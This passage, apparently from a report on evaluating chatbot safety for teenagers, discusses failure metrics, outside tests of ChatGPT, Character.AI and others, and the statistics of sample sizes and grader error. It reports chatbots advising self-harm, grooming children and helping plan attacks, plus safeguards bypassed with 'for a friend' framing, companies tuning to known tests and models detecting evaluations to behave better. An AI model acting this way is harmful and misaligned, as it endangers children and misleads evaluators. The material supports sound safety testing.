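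In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts and that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures describe users' state of mind, not the chatbot's mistakes. OpenAI also reported that its new model gave the desired kind of response in 91% of a set of test conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give the number of failures, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

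| Metric | Claim it can support | How to improve it without making anyone safer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate: share of harmful test requests that the chatbot declines | "Declines direct requests for self-harm instructions" | Test only blunt requests, or refuse everything that mentions self-harm |
| Harmful replies as a share of all replies | "This version gives fewer harmful replies than the last one" | Split answers into shorter messages, or add homework chats to the total |
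| Conversations with at least one harmful reply, as a share of all conversations | "Fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 test conversations on this topic" | Start a new conversation automatically after every ten messages |
| Users who got at least one harmful reply, as a share of all users in a month | "Fewer than 1 in 400 teenagers met a failure last month" | Count people who opened the app once and left |
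| User-reported harm, from complaints or surveys | "Fewer teenagers told us about a bad experience" | Hide the report button, or survey only satisfied users |
| Dependence, from questionnaires or experiments | "Teenagers who use it sleep as well as those who stop" | Leave out the heaviest users, or stop the study after a week |

As with Evolv's scanners, a company that reports its chatbot's refusal rate should also report a false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless requests, including requests for help, that the chatbot refuses.

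For a public commitment, conversations are usually a better unit than replies, because a reply such as "that sounds like a good plan" may be harmless or terrible depending on the previous message. The company has to define where a conversation begins and ends, or it can change the rate by moving the boundary. The share of users affected comes closest to answering a parent's question, but it hides repeated failures. If all 100 bad conversations had involved the same ten teenagers, ten each, the share would have fallen from 1 in 400 to 1 in 4,000. A company that reports this share should also say how many failures the worst-affected users had.

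Asking users to report harm works less well for chatbots than it did for Instagram. A girl who receives an unwanted sexual message knows that she didn't want it, but a girl who asks a chatbot for a plan to eat 600 calories a day may be pleased to get one. No AI company appears to have published a survey like BEEF, so the nearest equivalent is Common Sense Media's survey, which asked young users about unsuitable replies. A better survey would ask about events as well as feelings, for example whether the chatbot had ever helped the teenager hide something from their parents.

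Dependence is the hardest of the six to measure. Hours of use are easy to count, but they don't distinguish a teenager revising for an exam from one avoiding friends. An experiment can give better evidence of cause and effect. In 2020, Meta and the market research firm Nielsen asked selected Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a week. According to court documents described by TechSpot, those who did so reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and negative comparison with others. Meta ended the project without publishing it. In internal correspondence, staff questioned the result because they thought bad press about social media had influenced the participants. The objection is reasonable, since people who know they have quit may report the benefits they expect, but it was also a reason to run a better study. A chatbot company could recruit teenage volunteers with their parents'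 agreement, randomly assign half of them to take a month's break, and compare the two groups' sleep, time spent with friends and mood.

### The rulebook behind the number

Every failure rate also depends on rules about which replies count as failures. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, according to Reuters.

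Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, which prohibited content that sexualised children. It said it had removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. Three months earlier, attorneys general from 28 states had raised reports that Meta's assistant exposed children to sexually explicit content and that Meta did not warn parents, in a letter issued by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025).

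The document shows what the rules allowed, but not how often the chatbots behaved that way. Suppose testers had scored 3,000 conversations by those rules, and the chatbot had flirted with a child in 300 of them. The testers could have reported a failure rate of zero on sexual content, and an auditor who checked their arithmetic would have found no error. Only published scoring rules and borderline examples, like those the self-harm commitment calls for, would have exposed the problem.

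In January 2026, Reuters reported on more internal Meta documents, from New Mexico's lawsuit against the company. They included warnings from safety staff about companion chatbots capable of sexual interactions with minors, and notes that Zuckerberg wanted looser restrictions than staff had proposed. Meta said the state's account was inaccurate and relied on selected documents. The records are hard to reconcile with Meta's October 2025 assurances about age-appropriate protections, but they are mostly about decisions made in 2024. They also contain no count of harmful conversations to compare with a published figure, whereas Haugen's and Béjar's material included data that allowed such a comparison.

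### A short test for a published safety figure

Suppose the invented company advertises that "more than 99.99% of our chatbot's replies about self-harm are safe". This is true on the numbers above. A reader can judge how informative the claim is by asking six questions.

- What did the company divide by? It used all replies in conversations about self-harm, including thousands of harmless ones such as "How was school today?"
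- Whose rules decided which replies were unsafe? If the company won't show them, nobody else can interpret the percentage.
- Which failures could the company not have seen? It may have missed conversations in other languages, or those of teenagers whom it mistook for adults.
- What does the figure mean for one teenager over a month? Here it means a 1 in 400 chance of a reply that encourages or assists self-harm.
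- How could the figure improve while teenagers fared no better? The company could make the chatbot send shorter messages. Publishing the rate per conversation as well would make that trick easier to spot.
- What figure would the company accept as a failure? If it never named one, it can go on advertising the percentage however far it falls.

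## Testing the product from outside

Outsiders who can't see how a company arrived at its safety figure can produce their own. A tester opens an account posing as a 14-year-old, talks to the chatbot, scores its replies against written rules, repeats the test and publishes the results. Campaign groups and nonprofits have tested most of the popular chatbots this way since 2025, and the companies have disputed many of the findings. Much of the disagreement is about choices the testers made before they started testing.

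### Choosing what to ask

The conditions of use in the invented chatbot's self-harm commitment specify which conversations a tester should cover. The tester turns these into scenarios that describe who the teenager is, what she wants and how the conversation will develop. In one, a 15-year-old might say she is writing a story about a girl who cuts herself, then ask how the girl would hide it.

Testers should draw their scenarios from more than their own imagination. *Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) combines risk factors from experts with records of real incidents. KORA, a project that publishes open-source tests of how AI treats children, uses a language model to write scenarios for 26 risks and several age groups. This produces hundreds of scenarios with little effort, but their realism depends on how well the model imitates the way children talk.

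Testers also choose between ordinary prompts, which a teenager might type without thinking about filters, and adversarial prompts, which are written to get past them. Ordinary prompts show what users are likely to encounter, and adversarial prompts show how hard the safeguards are to defeat. A tester should report the two separately, or the company may dismiss the whole result as trickery. Some prompts are hard to classify. In *Fake Friend* (2025), a study of ChatGPT by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), researchers got past refusals by saying that a request was "for a friend" or "for a presentation". This technically defeats a safeguard, but most 13-year-olds could think of it. The invented company settled the question in advance by including homework requests in its commitment.

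### Setting up the accounts

*Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, a report on Character.AI by the American parents' group ParentsTogether Action, describes its test set-up in unusual detail. Adult researchers created accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15, using clean browsers and filling in a profile for each child. They told the chatbot the child's age within the first five minutes of every conversation. Character.AI could therefore recognise a child from either the account or the conversation, and couldn't easily blame the results on a missing date of birth. The stated and registered ages differed only for "Olivia", who said she was 12 but had an account registered to a 13-year-old, because the service doesn't accept younger children.

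A new account is quick to create and gives every conversation the same starting point. But a real teenager's account may hold months of chats, and that history can affect both the replies and the safeguards. A test account with a similar history is more realistic but takes weeks to build. If it behaves differently from a new one, the tester may not know which part of the history caused the difference. A tester with enough time should use both.

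The tester also has to decide whether to use the app or the programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts straight to a company's model. With an API, a small team can run thousands of prompts in a day and repeat them exactly. But Torney warns in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that API tests often leave out age settings, memory, crisis features and parental controls, so they may score a version of the product that no teenager has used. OpenAI, for instance, has said that ChatGPT passes the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to a different kind of model, which a test of one model over the API would miss.

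Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that KORA tested each model twice, once normally and once after telling the model it was talking to a child of a specific age. Every model scored higher the second time, by 26 points on average. An API test that never mentions age may therefore make a chatbot look less safe than it is on a teenager's account. It may still be a fair guide to how the chatbot responds to a teenager who signed up as an adult.

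### Holding the conversations

Tests that use single prompts are easy to run and let testers compare replies across products, but they can make a chatbot look safer than it is. Common Sense Media (2025) worked with Brainstorm, a mental-health lab at Stanford's medical school, to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots did somewhat better when a single message mentioned suicide or self-harm explicitly, but their safeguards weakened dramatically in long conversations. They also missed "breadcrumbs", the scattered signs of a mental illness, often by treating them as physical complaints or responding to a side issue instead.

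Long conversations are harder to compare because each one develops differently. A tester could partly solve this by asking the invented chatbot the same dangerous question at message 1, 20 or 80 of otherwise harmless chats. If the chatbot refuses at message 1 but answers at message 80, the length of the chat is the likely cause.

A person can hold these conversations, or a second AI can play the teenager. People notice subtly wrong replies and can follow them up, but they are slow. ParentsTogether's opening conversations lasted 15 minutes each, and at that pace the roughly 3,000 conversations needed to test the self-harm commitment would take one person 750 hours. A simulated teenager could hold them all in a few days, though it may not talk like a real one. Youth AI Safety Institute's *AI products need a key benchmark* describes a sensible compromise, in which human experts stress-test a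 product first and the institute then automates the checks that prove sound.

### Grading and publishing

The tester should write the scoring rules before reading any replies. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, three psychiatrists who treat children and adolescents decided in advance which of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource such as a hotline. They chose 201. If they had decided after reading the replies, a warm and sensible one might have persuaded them that no crisis resource was needed.

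Human graders can use clinical judgement, but they are expensive and don't always agree with each other. AI graders can score thousands of conversations overnight. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) tested their consistency by having models from three companies judge whether the same replies to requests for media recommendations suited a teenager, and found an agreement rate of 85.3%. Agreement doesn't prove that the graders are right, since they may all make the same mistakes. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) made a more informative comparison by checking an AI grader against clinicians and parents on 1,021 labels. As a precaution, the youth mental-health benchmark apgard never uses a model to grade itself.

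When testers publish their results, other people need the dates, account settings, scoring rules and transcripts to check the work, including transcripts of the conversations that went well. ParentsTogether and KORA published their conversations. CCDH let journalists check its work, and the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of CCDH's chats, according to PBS. Testers should remove any working instructions for self-harm before publishing. They may face some legal risk, because a company's terms can forbid accounts with false details.

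### What the main tests found

In its 2025 study, CCDH opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds and asked 20 questions from each, on self-harm, eating disorders or drugs. ChatGPT gave "Bridget", who was depressed, advice on cutting herself "safely" within two minutes and wrote suicide notes for her after 72 minutes. The researchers then sent all 60 questions to the API 20 times each and judged 638 of the 1,200 replies, or 53%, harmful. OpenAI said it was working on how the system identifies and handles sensitive prompts, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*.

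The 53% figure covers replies to 60 questions that CCDH chose because they were dangerous, so it doesn't measure the chance that a teenager's next chat will produce a harmful reply. It also comes from the API, not the three teenage accounts. Those accounts are better evidence of what a 13-year-old could get from the product, but three are too few to give a reliable rate.

In March 2026 CCDH and CNN published a test of ten chatbots. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported that researchers posed as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected 720 responses to 18 scenarios about planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. The prompts contained clues to a motive, such as racist or antisemitic language, according to the security association ASIS. Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity did so in 100% and Meta AI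 in 97%, while ChatGPT did so in 61%, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts*. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and Claude discouraged the violence in 76% of its responses.

Meta said it had taken steps to address the problems. Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models, and Character.AI said its disclaimers tell users that conversations are fictional. In these replies, none of the companies disputed what the chatbots wrote. Google and OpenAI have a fair point, because the researchers tested the chatbots in November and December 2025 (Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). But only a retest could show that the newer models are better. Claude's results also weaken any argument that the failures were unavoidable.

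KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* covered more everyday risks. An AI played a child in 1,144 conversations with 11 apps, and another AI graded the conversations, giving 47% of them a failing grade. Seven apps coached a simulated child on getting closer to a man in his twenties, and ten accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without a warning. Apps generally handled explicit subjects such as sexual abuse better than slow manipulation or growing attachment. KORA also ran 22 checks on each app's settings, policies and other visible features, and found that these looked safer than the conversations. On the combined score, the best app got a B and the worst an E.

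KORA acknowledges that these conversations were too short to capture bonds that build up over weeks. KORA also ran only four conversations per risk on each app, too few to compare two apps on a single risk such as self-harm.

ParentsTogether's researchers spent about 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI chatbots and logged 669 harmful replies. Of these, 296 involved grooming or sexual exploitation and 173 involved emotional manipulation. Some chatbots told children to hide a romantic relationship from their parents. The researchers chose popular chatbots that would appeal to each child, and after 15 minutes they dropped the ones that gave only perfunctory answers. The 26 that remained were probably riskier than a typical chatbot on the site, but also more like the ones a child would keep talking to.

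### Testing ChatGPT before and after it changed

A company can answer any of these tests by saying that it has since improved the product. The best way to check is to ask the same questions again from the same kind of account.

The Centre for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) ran its test again when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. Futurism reported that 63 of 120 GPT-5 replies were harmful (53%), compared with 52 of 120 for GPT-4o (43%). Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), notes from a briefing by the group, says the questions were the same as in the first study. If so, GPT-4o's rate of harmful replies to the same questions was 53% in the first study and 43% in the second, a difference as large as the one between the two models. The retest is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse, though it is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's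 promise of a safer model.

OpenAI reported soon afterwards that the share of GPT-5 replies passing its tests rose between the August and October 2025 versions, from 80.5% to 89% on self-harm instructions and from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health. OpenAI explains that AI graders scored these replies against its own policies, so a reply that CCDH would call harmful could still pass.

Improvements don't always last. In KORA's model tests, OpenAI's score rose by nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4, scored lower. xAI's Grok fell by about 11 points across three releases. Anthropic's models improved steadily.

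The most thorough retest so far is the Youth AI Safety Institute's assessment of ChatGPT for Teens. The institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August 2026, before the launch. Between August 25 and September 28, it repeated the same prompts on new accounts, after confirming that they had the teenage version. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period. The next table gives results from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, for the 201 prompts that the psychiatrists said called for a crisis resource.

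| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

Some topics changed more than the averages did. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for drug use. ChatGPT still refused sexual role-play, generally didn't explain how to self-harm, and gave advice that the reviewing clinicians often thought was sound. But the institute rated it an "unacceptable risk" because the institute requires chatbots to respond properly to at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures,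 and ChatGPT fell short on three of the five most serious harms.

OpenAI told Axios that, according to its own larger-scale data, more hotline resources were shown to under-18s over the same period (Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*). Both findings could be true. The institute measured replies to a fixed set of prompts, whereas the total number of hotline resources shown to teenagers would rise if more of them brought up suicide. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the share of crisis conversations in which it showed a hotline, before and after the launch.

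The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the model between the two rounds, so the teenage settings may not have caused the decline. The cause matters more to OpenAI's engineers than to parents, whose children get the model and settings together. The institute also didn't calculate how often its graders agreed, which makes the smaller changes, such as the one from 77% to 74%, hard to interpret.

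The dispute over alerts to parents is harder to settle. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent got an alert. The institute did get two alerts from an older account, which it had used for weeks of crisis testing after the launch. Each alert came within an hour of testing on the subject. The institute inferred that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations.

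OpenAI replied that the findings were inaccurate because parents can't receive alerts until about three hours after linking the accounts, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its interpretation, but it should have reported the two groups separately. In a cleaner test, researchers would link several accounts, use them only for homework for two weeks, and then disclose a crisis, so that the linking delay couldn't explain a missing alert. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to a help page only after reading the institute's draft, so parents who linked an account before then had no obvious way of knowing about the delay.

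The test of age detection had a similar problem. On accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, discussing middle school and saying they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never switched to the teenage version. The test shows that a 13-year-old could spend a week without the full protections, but it can't show that age detection doesn't work, because OpenAI says the system can take up to two weeks to decide.

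### Why testers disagree about the same product

In August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate judged more than half of ChatGPT's replies harmful, while Common Sense Media rated the chatbot only a "moderate risk" (The Business Standard's *New report reveals ChatGPT’s alarming responses to teens on sensitive issues*). By November, Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT's use for mental-health support "unacceptable". These judgments differ partly because testers measure different things.

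| Test | How testers reached the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH on ChatGPT | API, with 60 fixed questions | 53% of replies harmful |
| CCDH and CNN on ten chatbots | Accounts for 13-year-olds | ChatGPT offered help with violence 61% of the time |
| KORA on 11 apps | The real apps, with an AI playing the child | 47% of conversations failed |
| Youth AI Safety Institute on ChatGPT for Teens | Teenage accounts that people ran by hand | 26% of replies to crisis prompts gave no hotline, professional or medical resource |
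| ParentsTogether on Character.AI | Children's accounts that people ran by hand | About 13 harmful replies per hour |

Readers can't rank products by comparing these percentages, because CCDH mostly counted dangerous things that ChatGPT said, while the institute's 26% is based on helpful things that it left out. A chatbot that refused every question about self-harm and never mentioned a hotline would do well by CCDH's standard but fail the institute's.

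Testers and companies also disagree about what a feature is for. The institute found that teenagers could leave Study Hours, a period set by parents when ChatGPT is supposed to tutor them instead of giving answers, by deleting a short prefix from their message. OpenAI told Axios this was deliberate, because it had designed a flexible default instead of a lock. Both agree about what the software does, so the dispute is over what OpenAI led parents to expect. A more specific promise would have made that clear.

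The testers' advocacy and funding are another reason to look closely at their evidence. CCDH campaigns for stricter regulation, and Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. Neither fact shows that a result is wrong, and the institute's harsh rating suggests that OpenAI's money did not buy a favourable review. But these interests give readers good reason to prefer tests with public transcripts.

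### Whether real teenagers would have these conversations

Companies can object that testers provoke failures real teenagers would never encounter. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, building skills or productivity in a given week. Most of them aren't asking for a suicide plan, and a tester who sends 20 dangerous questions in a row doesn't behave like a typical teenager, or even like most teenagers in distress.

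This is a good objection to treating 53% as the share of all chats that go wrong, but it doesn't excuse the failures. The same teenager can use a chatbot for homework on Monday and ask it about cutting on Thursday, and some of the teenagers in the Pew survey had gone to one for emotional support. The self-harm commitment also covers only conversations about self-harm, however rare they are, so harmless chats about other subjects don't offset failures in those conversations.

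CCDH argues that companies can't dismiss the harmful replies as "rare misuse", because they were easy to get and others can reproduce them. KORA's results support this better than CCDH's own, because the failures it found came from ordinary chats in which a simulated child confided in an app or asked for advice. The "rare misuse" objection is stronger against tests in which adults steer a conversation towards a bad reply. ParentsTogether's researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics themselves and sometimes let the chatbot do so. Counting these cases separately would have made the result more convincing.

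A company that still thinks the testers' prompts are unrealistic could publish the mix of topics and conversation lengths on its teenage accounts, without releasing anyone's chats. Testers could then give more weight to common situations. Herlin asks AI companies for this kind of anonymised data, since only the companies can see what children ask.

### How a good test goes stale

A test usually becomes less informative once a company has seen it. If the questions are public, they can end up in the next model's training data, and the company can adjust its product to them. KORA describes a company that revised its chatbot's standing instructions and reran KORA's test to confirm that the changes worked. This is a good use of a free test and may well have made the product safer. But the more often a company does it, the more the score reflects its skill at KORA's test. Youth AI Safety Institute's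 *How we conduct AI risk assessments* warns that a company can improve on a benchmark without removing the harm behind it.

A cruder method is to fix only the responses to the exact prompts in a critical report. The invented chatbot might refuse to write a plan for eating 600 calories a day but still write a week of meals that adds up to 4,200 calories, which is the same diet. To catch this, a retest should include both the old questions and reworded versions of them. If the chatbot handles the old wording well and the new wording badly, the company has probably fixed only the examples.

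Models can also detect tests, and may then behave more carefully than they would with a real teenager. Developers have reported that the reasoning recent models write before a reply sometimes includes a statement that the conversation looks like an evaluation. Tests of teenage safeguards often contain obvious clues, such as a new account that asks about suicide in its first message or an old one that asks about a dozen mental illnesses in turn. Testers can make these clues less obvious by adding homework questions, spelling mistakes and gaps of several days. They can also run the same scenarios with and without these additions and compare the results.

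The main remedy for stale test scenarios is to keep some of them secret. A tester could publish half as examples and keep the other half secret until new scenarios replace them. The company can't check secret scenarios for fairness, so an independent panel should review them. Each use also makes a scenario less secret, because every prompt a tester types reaches the company's servers. CCDH turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train on a user's chats, which helps, but it is safer to use each secret scenario only once.

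Retests should also come without warning. CCDH has said it will test GPT-6, so OpenAI knows to expect a test, but a company can prepare much less if it doesn't know the date, the accounts or the questions. The Youth AI Safety Institute gives companies its findings before publication and notes any changes they make in the meantime. Sharing findings early is fair to the company and can catch mistakes, as the dispute over linked accounts shows. The tester can describe the failures without handing over every scenario, so that the next test is still useful.

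For the invented chatbot, an outside tester might use published scenarios in 1,500 conversations and hidden scenarios of similar difficulty in another 1,500. If the chatbot fails once on the published scenarios and ten times on the hidden ones, the company has probably tuned it to the published ones. The tester should report both failure counts and use the hidden scenarios to judge whether the company met its commitment.

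## How sample sizes and error rates limit what a test shows

Suppose a tester holds 200 conversations about self-harm with the invented chatbot. If the chatbot's failure rate were 1 in 1,000, each conversation would have a 99.9% chance of going well. The chance of all 200 going well would be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%, so a chatbot with this failure rate would usually pass the test even though it breaks the company's commitment.

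The commitment requires 95% confidence, so a chatbot that fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations may pass the test no more than 5% of the time. Its chance of getting through n conversations without a failure is 0.999ⁿ, so the tester needs at least 2,995 conversations to bring that chance down to 5%.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. If n independent conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate (roughly the highest rate compatible with the result) is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 200 conversations without a failure, the bound is 1.5%, or 1 in 67, and 3,000 such conversations lower it to 1 in 1,000. If a tester holds 1,500 conversations on published scenarios and 1,500 on hidden ones but trusts only the hidden half, the bound is 1 in 500. Judging the commitment on hidden scenarios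 alone takes about 3,000 conversations on them.

### Why a good chatbot can fail the test

A chatbot can meet the commitment and still be likely to fail a test that requires 3,000 conversations without a failure. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. A company can improve those odds by agreeing to a longer test that allows a few failures.

| Failures allowed | Conversations needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
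|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | About 10,500 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 10 | About 17,000 | 76% | Over 99% |

In every row, a chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing, so the longer tests let more good chatbots pass without letting more bad ones through. The longer tests also cost more, and 17,000 conversations would be practical only with an AI playing the teenager.

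The tester has to fix the number of conversations and the number of failures allowed before starting. Otherwise a company could rerun the shortest test until its chatbot passed. A chatbot whose failure rate was exactly at the limit would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Publishing every attempt would reveal the reruns.

Showing that a chatbot is over the limit takes much less work than showing that it is under. A chatbot that fails at the limit of 1 in 1,000 conversations has a less than 2% chance of failing two or more times in 200. A campaign group that finds two failures has good grounds for saying that the company broke its promise, provided the 200 conversations fit the published conditions of use and the group didn't leave out any that went well. A single failure is weak evidence, because a chatbot at the limit would produce at least one 18% of the time.

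### Fifty scenarios repeated sixty times

These calculations assume that the conversations are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. A tester who runs each of 50 scenarios 60 times has 3,000 transcripts but far fewer than 3,000 independent trials.

The chatbot might always fail on 1 in every 500 kinds of conversation that teenagers have about self-harm, such as those in a particular slang, and never fail on the rest. If all the kinds are equally common, its failure rate would be 1 in 500, twice the limit. A random set of 50 scenarios would have a 90% chance of including none of the kinds it fails on, and 3,000 transcripts generated from those scenarios would then all be clean. With 3,000 different scenarios, the chance of missing the problem would be about 1 in 400.

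With most real chatbots, repeated runs of a scenario fall somewhere between always giving the same result and being fully independent. Under a formula from survey research, n conversations with m runs of each scenario count as about n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. Here r is 0 if repeats of a scenario are no more alike than any other two conversations, and 1 if they always give the same result. With 60 repeats and an r of only 0.1, the 3,000 conversations count as about 435, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 1 in 145.

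Published tests often have far fewer scenarios than their totals suggest. CCDH's 1,200 replies from ChatGPT came from 60 questions. The more than 4,000 prompts that the Youth AI Safety Institute ran on ChatGPT included only 390 different ones on mental health and 168 on child development. Repeating a question shows how much a chatbot's answers to it vary, and is useful for comparing a product before and after a change. A tester needs more scenarios to learn how a chatbot handles untested questions.

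### What a score on hard questions can tell a parent

A bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models it put into ChatGPT that August, contains its first scores for under-18s. The main model scored 0.987 on self-harm, so 1.3% of its replies broke OpenAI's rules. This rate isn't comparable to the invented company's limit of 0.1%, because OpenAI chose some of its most challenging examples for the test and warns that the scores don't estimate how often failures happen in typical use. OpenAI also runs its content evaluations without the filters that protect users in the product.

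The table of scores omits the sample sizes needed to judge how precise each score is. A score of 0.987 could mean one failure in 77 examples or 13 in 1,000. The true failure rate on such examples could be as high as 6% in the first case and about 2% in the second. On eating disorders, the new model scored 0.808 and the June version of its predecessor scored 0.635, yet OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences. With more than about 50 examples per model, a gap of 17 points would normally be significant on a standard test. The set may have been small, or OpenAI may have used a stricter test because it was making many comparisons at once.

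The same model did worse in long simulated conversations designed to draw out bad replies. Of its messages about self-harm, 90.1% complied with the rules, down from 96.7% for the June version, a drop OpenAI called significant. OpenAI added that experiments with live users had shown no increase in undesirable self-harm replies. All three findings can be true because each describes a different set of conversations.

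On a product as large as ChatGPT, even a low failure rate can mean thousands of failures. OpenAI estimates that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each had two conversations a week that showed these signs, there would be about 10 million such conversations a month, and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 10,000 failures. Reducing these to ten a month would require a rate of 1 in a million, and a tester would need about 3 million conversations without a failure to show that the company had achieved it.

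### When most of the flagged failures are false

Few testers can read thousands of transcripts, so many use an AI grader. Suppose the grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of good conversations. If the chatbot fails in 0.1% of 100,000 conversations, the grader flags 90 of the 100 failures. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good conversations, so about 92% of its 1,089 flags are false.

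The problem arises because the failures are rare. In a footnote, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the company's monitoring to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A tester who reported the raw share of flagged conversations would put the failure rate at 1.09%, about 11 times the true figure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) proves that the raw share is an unbiased estimate only if the grader is perfect. Statisticians have had a correction since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published one, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. In plain terms it is:

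true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, the true rate. The tester rarely knows the two error rates in advance, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating them from a calibration set, a batch of replies whose correct labels are known and can be compared with the grader's.

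The correction works well when failures are common. When the failure rate is near 1 in 1,000, the correction is too sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate is 1% but the tester estimates 0.9%, the corrected failure rate more than doubles, to 0.21%. If the tester estimates 1.1%, the corrected rate falls below zero. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 conversations that people had already checked and found to be good.

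Having people read every flagged transcript is much easier. A test of 3,000 conversations would produce about 33, which two clinicians could read in a few days. Human review removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches 90% of failures, the tester needs about 3,330 conversations with no confirmed failure, instead of 3,000, to support the same claim. Reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts is a poor way to check the 90%, since only about 1 in 10,000 of them contains a failure. The tester can learn more by adding transcripts with known failures and counting how many the grader flags.

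Human reviewers disagree too. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies in serious mental-health conversations were desirable, they agreed only 71–77% of the time. Those cases were difficult, and the question was broad. Reviewers should agree more often on the invented company's narrower question of whether the chatbot encouraged or assisted self-harm.

### What happens to teenagers the company takes for adults

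Even a flawless test of a chatbot's teenage version doesn't show how safe the chatbot is for teenagers who don't get that version. If a chatbot has a million users and 10% are minors, an age detector that catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults will miss 10,000 minors and flag 45,000 adults.

| | Gets the teenage version | Gets the adult version |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 90,000 | 10,000 |
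| 900,000 adults | 45,000 | 855,000 |

A third of the people in the teenage version are adults, and 10,000 minors, a tenth of the total, have the adult version. Suppose the teenage version fails in 0.1% of conversations about self-harm and the adult version in 5%. If every minor has the same number of these conversations, the failure rate for minors is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.59%. This is nearly six times the promised rate, and about 85% of the failures happen in the adult version. Minors who pass as adults may also have riskier conversations than other minors, which would make the true rate higher.

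The company would still have kept its self-harm commitment, because the commitment covers only accounts that the company treats as under 18. A parent should therefore read the commitment's failure rate together with the company's age-detection figure.

Making the teenage version perfect would lower the combined rate only to 0.5%. Raising the detector's catch rate from 90% to 98% instead would lower it to 0.2%, but the detector would probably flag more adults.

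### Five chatbots that recognised children and kept talking

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity) could recognise a child from the conversation alone, and what the chatbots did next. The companies' policies barred users under 13, except that Google let younger children use Gemini through a parent-supervised account.

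The researchers wrote messages in the style of children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling mistakes to match. Some messages gave the child's age, birthday or school grade. Others only hinted at it, for example with a question about second-grade arithmetic. A program typed the messages into each chatbot's website and asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. At the end of each session it asked for a short poem about dogs, to check that the chatbot hadn't blocked the user. The team ran 1,050 sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, including some in the style of teenagers and adults for comparison.

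The next table shows how often the chatbots guessed an age under 13.

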